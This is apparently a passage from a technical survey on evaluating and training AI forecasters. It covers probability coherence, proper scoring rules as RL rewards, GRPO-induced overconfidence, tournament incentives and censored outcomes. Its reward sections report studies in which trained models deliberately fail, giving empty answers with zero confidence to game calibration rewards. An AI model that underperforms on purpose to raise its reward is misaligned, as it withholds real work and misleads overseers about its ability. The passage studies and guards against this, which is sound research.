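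profit = max over stakes b, min over outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake bᵢ is a bet against it. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The parts add up to 0.7833, so a bettor could profit by betting on both parts and against the combined range. With a stake of a third of a dollar on each bet, the guaranteed profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents. The same number, about 0.011, is the smallest amount by which each probability must be allowed to move to make the three coherent.

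Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), but models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in coherence.

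When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. Its answers depended on context. Adding a remark that the requester's gut feeling was "around 70%" increased the incoherence roughly tenfold, and adding a relevant news headline also increased it. Randomness can't explain the inconsistency between separate conversations, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions.

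The improvement from asking everything together may mean that the model has one belief, which it expresses more accurately when it can see how the questions relate, or only that it adjusts its answers until they add up. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within one chat as a weaker property than coherence across independent conversations, because coherence across conversations would show that a single distribution can represent all the answers. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a coherent model can still be wrong, since putting 100% on one absurd outcome is coherent.

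Their events all had the same yes-or-no format. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared formats directly in Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated probabilities. Jev's probability for the same answer differed by 0.09 between yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. When three separate yes-or-no questions covered all the possibilities, the probabilities added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Such gaps have little effect on a Brier score. If the model reports its belief in one format and is off by 0.09 in the other, its expected loss is only 0.008 higher in the second (own calculation). The gaps matter more to a user who evacuates at a fixed threshold, because rephrasing the question could change the decision.

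### Predicting decisions from a stated probability

Incoherent answers could still be imperfect expressions of one underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) on nine models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 500 cases per area and asked for 16 separate outputs on each case: a numerical probability, two other ratings of likelihood, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

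Their statistical model assumes that a single number z between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, lies behind all 16 outputs. The stated probability varies around z, and the chance of each decision rises with it:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b ln(z/(1 − z)), with b > 0

P is the probability that the model chooses to act, and a and b are constants fitted for each kind of decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred the hidden number z from some outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

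In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the full set of answers. For example, if the full set ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly (own calculation). Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer guides to their decisions.

Even if a model's stated probabilities predict its decisions well, that doesn't prove the numbers are right. If a model always stated 90% when it acted as though the chance were 70%, its statements could still rank cases perfectly. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the belief at which each model switched decisions with the threshold in the prompt. They described equivalent choices as a probability threshold, as how much worse one error was than the other, and as a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept the bet than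 to make the equivalent decision. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, came closest to the correct thresholds, and the wording had little effect on its choices. The thresholds ranged only from 5% to 33%, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model distinguishes between 90% and 99%.

### What can count as an honest report

These results support calling a probability honest in some settings. In capable models, a stated probability reflects something that also guides their decisions, so it makes sense to ask whether the two agree. But this underlying belief may not exist in fixed form before the model starts to answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for several probabilities after each round. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning.

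If a system gives landfall a 70% chance in one conversation and 60% in another, it may have formed a different belief each time and reported both honestly. The inconsistency shows that its beliefs are unstable, not that it misreported them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly separates truthful reporting from coherence, because someone can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability. Results from MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, are therefore easier to interpret for models whose beliefs are stable across prompts.

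It would be stronger evidence of misreporting if a system gave a probability of 20% and then, in the same conversation, repeatedly accepted bets that make sense only above 60%. The evaluator would still have to rule out a misunderstanding of the bet or a taste for risk. All the unknowns in Smolin and Wilder's study had yes-or-no answers, so no comparable test yet covers the other formats. A model's stated probability for a storm may agree with its decisions while its 90% range for the same storm reflects a different belief.

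## Using scores as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A developer who trains on a loss, such as the Brier score, subtracts it from the reward. For a storm forecast, a proper score can be the whole reward, because nothing the model says affects whether the storm makes landfall. That reason no longer holds when a model answers a question and then states its confidence in that answer, because the model can make the claim "my answer is correct" false by answering wrongly on purpose.

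### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, so training encourages confident guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence from this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, c the stated confidence, and p the chance that the answer is correct given what the model knows. Then

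reward = y − (c − y)²
expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues prove this theorem.

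They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For training, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table also shows average results on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

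| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
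| Brier loss only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second experiment on mathematics problems, it lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy nearly unchanged. The gain was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward seems to matter more than the analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

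An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On those questions, the RLCR model's confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be correct. Averages over datasets can also mislead. The correctness-only model's stated confidence was 85% to 100% on nearly every question, so it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

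### When a wrong answer pays more

For the last row of the table, Damani and colleagues took the accurate model in the second row and trained it further on the Brier loss alone, with no reward for correctness. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its calibration was perfect because those answers were wrong. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the reply that contained the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%.

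Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the Brier loss doesn't have too much weight. If the reward subtracts k times the Brier loss, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

p − k p(1 − p)

while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0. With k = 2 and a 30% chance of success, the honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so failing on purpose pays more. The table gives the expected reward for honest attempts under three rewards (own calculations).

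| Chance of success | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

For k above 1, the model gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 1 − 1/k. The earlier result that a sum of proper scores is proper for any positive weights doesn't apply here. It assumes that reports don't affect outcomes, but the model's answer determines whether the claim "my answer is correct" is true.

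Under the log loss, no finite reward for correctness is large enough to make an honest attempt worthwhile on every question, because when the chance of success is very small, the expected log loss exceeds the expected gain from being correct. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the log loss gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier loss was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log loss kept trying to answer (see the first table).

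### The general condition

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this kind of deliberate failure confidence reward hacking. They consider every reward that pays f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Such a reward gives no incentive to misstate confidence or to fail on purpose if and only if three conditions hold:

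- p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1
- as confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises
- at confidences close to zero, f is at least as large as g

The first two conditions make the reward proper. The third ensures that a model has no reason to lower its chance of success. Let V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) be the expected reward for an honest attempt. Its slope is f(p) − g(p), because the remaining terms cancel under the first condition, and the third condition keeps this slope from being negative. Since f never falls and g never rises, the slope is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer only has to check that f(0) is at least g(0). When the penalty is k times the Brier loss, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k can be at most 1.

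Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention. Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed a rule, like those of some school exams, that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being correct exceeds t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

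A stated confidence of c can stand for a decision to answer under every rule with t below c and decline under the others. If w(t) is the weight given to the rule with threshold t, the total reward is

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a correct answer
g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward satisfying the three conditions has this form, apart from fixed bonuses for correct and incorrect answers, where the bonus for correct answers is at least as large as the one for incorrect answers. The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is the RLCR reward (own calculation). RLCR therefore trains a model on all these abstention rules at once. Training on only one threshold gives less information about confidence. When Damani and colleagues rewarded abstention with half a point, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31,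 compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

Tan and colleagues then looked for deliberate failure in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model, after training with different rewards. The easy HotpotQA questions include all the necessary sources, and the hard ones don't.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
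| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 20.9% | 40.6% | 31.4% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the Brier loss in the reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. This selective failure could be hard to notice if overall accuracy is rising during training. Late in training, some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the same reward did little harm on hard BigMath questions, where the model's chance of success was usually below the 50% threshold, so training doesn't necessarily find the strategy of failing even when there is an incentive to fail.

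The fifth row shows a way to keep the log loss. With a weight of about 0.19, failing deliberately raises the expected reward only when the chance of success is below about 1.3% (own calculation), and the researchers saw no sign of deliberate failure.

Satisfying the conditions doesn't guarantee good results either. One reward that satisfies them, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), penalizes confident errors without limit. It produced well-calibrated confidence on BigMath, but accuracy on the medium DeepMath questions was only 22.6%.

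### Several candidate answers

A doctor often needs a list of possible diagnoses more than a single best guess. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to list several different answers in one reply and give each its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss of the confidences. With three answers, each correct one adds a full point, while each Brier loss has a weight of one third, so the model can never increase its reward by deliberately including a wrong answer (own calculation). If only one answer can be correct, a formatting rule also requires the confidences to sum to at most 1.

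Puri and colleagues compared this with sampling a single-answer RLCR model three times. On a medical dataset, where several diagnoses can count as correct, the coverage of correct diagnoses rose from 0.65 to 0.77, and the replies used about 63% fewer tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On short programming tasks, the number of correct programs per set rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and the accuracy of the first answer also rose, from 27% to 48%.

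The reward scores each confidence separately, so it gives a model no credit for capturing the tendency of two diagnoses to be correct together. Separate Brier scores for power cuts in two towns have the same limitation.

In *SanSi* (2026), a model choosing between listed options states a probability for each and draws its answer at random from those probabilities, so its answer and confidence are not separate. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the probability the model gave it. If an option is correct with probability d and the model gives it probability s, the expected reward for drawing it is d − s. Training therefore raises s when it is below d and lowers it when it is above, until the two match. On average, each training step goes in the same direction as a step that reduces the Brier loss.

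This works only because each step treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number. If the true probabilities were 70% and 30%, maximizing the expected reward directly would give 60% and 40% (own calculation). In three training runs, the method's calibration error was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, and the two had similar accuracy.

### Crediting samples for the distribution they form

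For numeric questions, a developer can sample several answers and treat them as a distribution. If each sample's reward is its negative squared error, training removes the spread that should express uncertainty, as in the traffic simulators described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distribution-Aware Reward, which applies the CRPS to the whole set of samples. Each sample's reward is how much including it improves the set's CRPS.

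In the paper's example, the samples are 3, 4 and 8, and the correct value is 5. The CRPS of the full set is 0.89 (own calculation).

| Sample | Minus squared error | CRPS without this sample | Reward for this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

Under squared error, 8 is by far the worst sample. Distribution-Aware Reward gives 8 as much reward as 4 because 8 is the only sample above the correct value. The sample at 3 adds little because 4 is also below the correct value.

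Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 12 samples per question to predict the running time and memory use of code and three properties of molecules. Across these five datasets, the average coverage error of 90% ranges was 0.03, compared with 0.15 after supervised training and 0.42 after training on squared error. The researchers applied the same recalibration to all three methods before measuring these errors, so the figures don't show how good the raw ranges were.

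Predictions also improved. The rank correlation between predicted and actual running times was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for supervised training and 0.60 for squared error. Adding a bonus for variety to the squared-error reward didn't help on this task. On the molecules, the method beat the other language models but did worse than a specialised model that used three-dimensional structures.

The method uses the uncorrected CRPS formula, so 12 independent samples from a normal distribution score best on average when that distribution's standard deviation is 0.85 times the true one (own calculation).

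### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. In its standard form, an answer's training signal is

(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and answers with a negative signal less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores removes units from the signal. If a developer records wave heights in kilometres instead of metres, every CRPS becomes 1,000 times smaller, but so does the standard deviation, and the signal stays the same. The division makes it easier to train on questions with different units, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it also makes models extremely overconfident.

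The standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes how much each outcome counts. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The table shows the advantage of the 90% forecast over the 80% forecast (own calculations).

| | If it happens (80%) | If it doesn't (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log reward | +0.12 | −0.69 | −0.04 |
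| Difference after dividing | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so training favours the correct forecast of 80%. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, so the 90% forecast has the advantage because it scores better four times out of five. With two samples, the signal reflects only which forecast scored better, not by how much. Larger groups retain more information, but Bereket and Leskovec show that the distortion remains and reinforces itself, because it grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

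The first test used a minimal model and 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With the log score as the reward, standard GRPO learned to forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%. In the second test, Qwen3-4B learned to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells, using data from real experiments. Standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.29. Removing its division step lowered the error to 0.04, about the same as for two other training methods that don't divide. All four methods had an accuracy of 67% to 68%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

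Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also trained without the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* did too, and it also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because that penalty trades forecast quality against similarity to the original. On held-out news questions, the calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to between 0.043 and 0.095, depending on the score used for training.

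Removing the division brings back the problem of units. A developer can avoid both problems by dividing each question type's rewards by a constant chosen in advance, but must then decide how much each type should count.

### When one sample's reward depends on the others

Subtracting the group's average is harmless if each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that it changes what training aims at if the reward also depends on the other answers. Suppose each answer earns a bonus for being different from the rest. An answer that moves away from the group raises its own bonus, but it also makes the other answers more distinctive and raises theirs. That increases the average that GRPO subtracts, so the answer loses credit for helping the group. With K answers in a group, a bonus based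 on differences between pairs keeps only this fraction of its proper weight:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The fraction is zero for two answers, one third for four and three sevenths for eight, and it never reaches one half.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would, so that its answers would vary in the same proportions as real people's. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and the model's squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With eight samples, the error was 0.18. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the error to about 0.08 with either group size.

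The CRPS has a term of this kind, since its spread term is the average distance between pairs of samples. How much GRPO weakens it depends on how the developer divides the credit (own calculations, assuming no division by the standard deviation):

- If each sample's reward is minus its own distance from the outcome, plus half its average distance from the other samples, the spread term is cut by the full amount. With four samples, the best strategy under GRPO is to draw only from the middle third of the believed distribution. For the earlier wind forecast, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, every sample would fall between about 37.8 and 42.2 metres per second. Even very large groups would cover only the middle half.
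- If every sample gets the CRPS of the whole group as its reward, all the rewards are equal. Subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from.
- If each sample gets credit for its own contribution, as in Distribution-Aware Reward, the spread term keeps (K − 2)/(K − 1) of its weight. With 12 samples this is 10/11, compared with 11/12 if GRPO didn't subtract the average.

Distribution-Aware Reward is therefore almost unaffected by this problem. A developer who uses the simpler split in the first case can multiply the spread term by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 for four samples. No multiplier works for two samples, because GRPO then cancels the spread term completely.

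### Training on mixed question types

No published training run appears to reward one model for yes-or-no, numeric and interval forecasts together. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes accuracy and Brier rewards for questions about news events, and different rewards for numerical forecasting models.

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) combines two kinds of reward for a single question. A model predicts which of eight ordered ranges will contain the measured speedup of a computer program. Part of the reward is for naming the correct range, and another part can be a CRPS over the probabilities the model assigns to the eight ranges. The two parts don't conflict the way correctness and confidence can, because the model's answer doesn't affect how fast the program runs.

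In the digit-by-digit method of Yan and colleagues, the same calculation gives both the probability of an event, such as "more than 50 homes will flood", and the CRPS of a full numeric forecast. A developer could therefore train on yes-or-no and numeric labels for the same quantity, and the answers would automatically agree. If both kinds of label used the log loss, the losses would also be on the same scale.

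For other combinations, a developer would have to choose weights, and could choose them as freely as an evaluator who adds up scores. A training run also needs a penalty for answers that a program can't read, and the size of that penalty depends on the score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used −1 for the Brier reward and −8 for the log reward. Under the log reward, a penalty of −1 would have penalized an unreadable answer less than a forecast of 20% for an event that happened (own calculation).

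### Prizes for the best forecaster

Human forecasters face a similar distortion when only the winner gets a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. GRPO's division creates the same contest between two sampled forecasts.

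This happens in real competitions. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, said he modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best score on a small test is running a similar contest, and may select an overconfident model that got lucky.

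Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A forecaster can state infinitely many different probabilities, but there are only finitely many ways the contest can turn out, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is a lottery. With two forecasters and one event, the first forecaster's chance of winning is

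½ + ½ × (second forecaster's Brier score − first forecaster's Brier score)

A forecaster's own report affects this chance only through a proper score, so reporting honestly maximises it. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95% (own calculation). Dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities but would reward dishonesty, because the sum depends on the outcome.

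The lottery's weakness is that luck largely decides the winner. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows, but slowly. Suppose the true probability is always 80%, and one forecaster always reports 80% while the other always reports 90%. The better forecaster needs about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of winning. Comparing their total Brier scores would take only about 170 events, as long as both still reported honestly (own calculations).

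Metaculus takes a middle course by dividing its tournament prizes among many forecasters. Until March 2024, a forecaster's share depended on the exponential of their total score. Because the exponential cancels the logarithm in the score, forecasters who thought an event more likely than the crowd did could maximize their expected prize by stating the highest probability allowed, regardless of the number of independent questions (own calculation, assuming natural logarithms and a large field).

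The squared-score system described earlier replaced this rule, and forecasters with a negative total now get nothing. According to Metaculus, squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question. It also rewards some exaggeration, because the average of a squared total rises with the total's variance as well as its mean. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% on every question, everyone else says 50%, and the forecaster must give the same answer throughout. The best answer is the maximum of 99.9% with a single question, about 88% with ten independent questions and about 72% with a hundred (own calculation). Adding questions reduces the exaggeration less when they are closely related, because a hundred questions about one election may provide little more independent information than a handful.

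## Questions still open when the score is due

Every score described so far needs an outcome, but some questions may still be open when an evaluation is due. Suppose a city asks two AI systems in January which of a hundred events will happen by the end of December, and wants to compare the systems in July. Scoring only the questions that have resolved by July is biased, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve before the deadline only as yes.

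Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening by December, and 15 have happened by July. On those 15 questions, a system that gave the correct forecast of 30% every time has a Brier score of 0.49, while one that always gave 100% has a perfect score of 0. Once all the outcomes are known at the end of the year, the expected scores are 0.21 for the first system and 0.70 for the second (own calculation).

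The same bias affects benchmarks built from old questions. To avoid waiting for answers, researchers often test a model on questions that people asked before a certain date and that have since resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040. Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias. If a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

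Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another gave away their answers in this way. If a system's average Brier score is 0.20, answering a typical 10% of the questions perfectly would improve it by 0.02 (own calculation). That is slightly more than the 0.017 gap between expert humans and the best AI systems when ForecastBench introduced its Brier Index.

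Their remedy is to keep only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test, which means selecting questions by deadline and not by whether they have resolved. This doesn't help with questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports, since the news mostly covers things that happened. On one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

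### Averaging over the days a question stayed open

Waiting for every deadline still isn't enough if forecasters can update and the evaluator averages the daily scores. Suppose a question lasts at most two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening each day if it has not happened yet. The honest report is 1 − 0.8² = 36% on the first day and 20% on the second, if the question is still open.

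If the evaluator averages the Brier scores over only the days the question stayed open, the first-day report p makes up the whole average when the event happens on day one, and half of it otherwise. The part of the expected loss that depends on p is

0.2(1 − p)² + ½ × 0.16(1 − p)² + ½ × 0.64p² = 0.28(1 − p)² + 0.32p²

This is lowest at p = 0.28/0.60, or about 47%. Exaggerating pays because an early yes doubles the weight of the first day's forecast.

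The evaluator can avoid this by giving each day a weight of one half in advance and counting the second day's loss as zero if the event has already happened. The expression then becomes 0.18(1 − p)² + 0.32p², which is lowest at the honest report of 36%. The table gives the expected loss over both days, assuming an honest second-day report (own calculations).

| First-day report | Average over open days only | Weights fixed in advance |
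|---|---|---|
| 36% (honest) | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| 47% | 0.213 | 0.185 |

The distortion is larger for questions that stay open longer. If the same 36% chance comes from a constant daily risk over 100 days, the best first-day report is about 77% (own calculation). Only forecasters who can update have this incentive. If a system must keep one report throughout, its average score over the open days equals the Brier score of that report, so the best report is 36%.

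The IARPA contest described earlier averaged scores in this way. Merkle and Hartman cite a question about a military conflict between China and North Korea in 2014, which would have closed early if a conflict had begun. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule of two public platforms, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, was not proper either. In some situations, forecasters could expect a better score by stating a much higher probability than they believed. The scores affected more than leaderboard rankings, because Good Judgment recruited its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of the people on its open platform.

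When a question resolves early, Metaculus still counts the days up to the scheduled closing date but gives those after the resolution a score of zero. It calls this score truncation. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve early only as yes, so without truncation a forecaster could start close to 100% and lower the forecast towards the end. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question whose weight the platform has to decide in advance.

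Truncation gives some correct forecasts low scores. Suppose a forecaster says 80% from the start and the question resolves yes a tenth of the way through. Their Baseline score is about +7 instead of +68, while someone who said 20% loses about 13 points instead of 132 (own calculation). Scoring the time after resolution at any other fixed value would preserve the incentive as well as zero does, because no report can change that value.

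### Censoring the forecast

A question can also ask when something will happen. Suppose a system forecasts the time until the next major hurricane hits the city, and the evaluator checks after four years. If no major hurricane has hit by then, the evaluator knows only that the time is longer than four years, so the observation is censored.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, propose to censor the forecast in the same way as the data and then apply an ordinary proper score. Let F(s) be the stated probability that the event happens by time s, f(s) its density, and c the checking time. The method leaves the forecast unchanged up to c and merges everything later into a single outcome, "not yet". The censored log score is then

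−ln f(y) if the event happened at time y
−ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by time c

Yan and colleagues' training loss for censored labels has the same form, as does Metaculus's rule for outcomes beyond the end of a question's range. The censored CRPS is

∫ F(s)² ds from 0 to y, plus ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds from y to c, if the event happened at time y
∫ F(s)² ds from 0 to c, if it has not happened by time c

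This score is the ordinary CRPS without the thresholds after c. Each remaining threshold corresponds to a yes-or-no question, such as "Will it happen within three years?", that the evaluator can answer at year four whether or not the event has happened. The total is proper because the Brier score for each question is proper.

Suppose the system forecasts that the hurricane is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten years, so F(s) = s/10. If it hasn't come by year four, the censored CRPS is 4³/300 = 0.213. If it came at year two, the first integral is 0.027 and the second is 0.987, for a censored CRPS of 1.013. The censored log scores for the two cases are 0.51 and 2.30 (own calculations).

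As time passes, the evaluator only has to add to the CRPS. For example, if the hurricane comes at year seven, the thresholds between years four and ten add 1.02 to the earlier 0.213, giving the ordinary CRPS of 1.233 (own calculation).

### What the checking time hides

Suppose a second system gives the same probabilities up to year four but spreads the remaining 60% evenly over the following century. Its average forecast is 33 years, compared with 5 years for the first system (own calculation). But both systems get the same score at year four, whatever has happened by then. The censored scores are strictly proper only for the part of the forecast up to the checking time, and no other score could distinguish these two systems using the same data.

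*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) proves that quantiles, and ranges between two quantiles, remain elicitable up to the checking time c. To score a quantile, the evaluator replaces any stated value or outcome later than c with c, then computes the pinball loss. Ranges are cut off at c in the same way and scored with the interval score. At the four-year check, the first system's 90% range of 0.5 to 9.5 years becomes 0.5 to 4 years. If the event has not happened by then, the range scores 3.5, the same as a stated range of 0.5 to 50 years would (own calculation). The paper also proves that the mean is not elicitable from censored data, because it depends on how the forecast distributes probability after c. A developer who wants to compare systems before all the events have happened should therefore ask for medians or other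 quantiles instead of expected times.

Joint forecasts need the censored energy score. The evaluator replaces every time later than c with c, in both the forecast's draws and the outcome, and then computes the ordinary energy score. Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to two scenarios, in which two towns get their power back after 10 and 30 hours, or after 20 and 50 hours. At hour 24, the first town has had power since hour 12 and the second still has none. The scenarios become (10, 24) and (20, 24), and the outcome is (12, 24). The average distance to the outcome is 5 hours and the spread term is 2.5, so the score is 2.5 (own calculation). The second town adds nothing to the score yet because both scenarios correctly had it without power at hour 24.

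Jonkers and colleagues also used this score to train models that generate joint samples of event times. In a simulation with ten event times per case, the trained model had a censored energy score of 1.34, close to the 1.31 of the true distribution. A model that treated censored times as real event times scored 1.64. But on the full, uncensored times, the first model scored 14.3, compared with 9.5 for the true distribution. A model can therefore score almost as well as the true distribution on censored data and still predict later events badly.

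### Scores that favour early forecasts

Taggart and colleagues simulated the failure times of 10,000 products to see which scores rank forecasters correctly. Two of their forecasters had the same information about each product. One used it correctly, while the other expected the remaining time to failure to be, on average, half as long as it really was.

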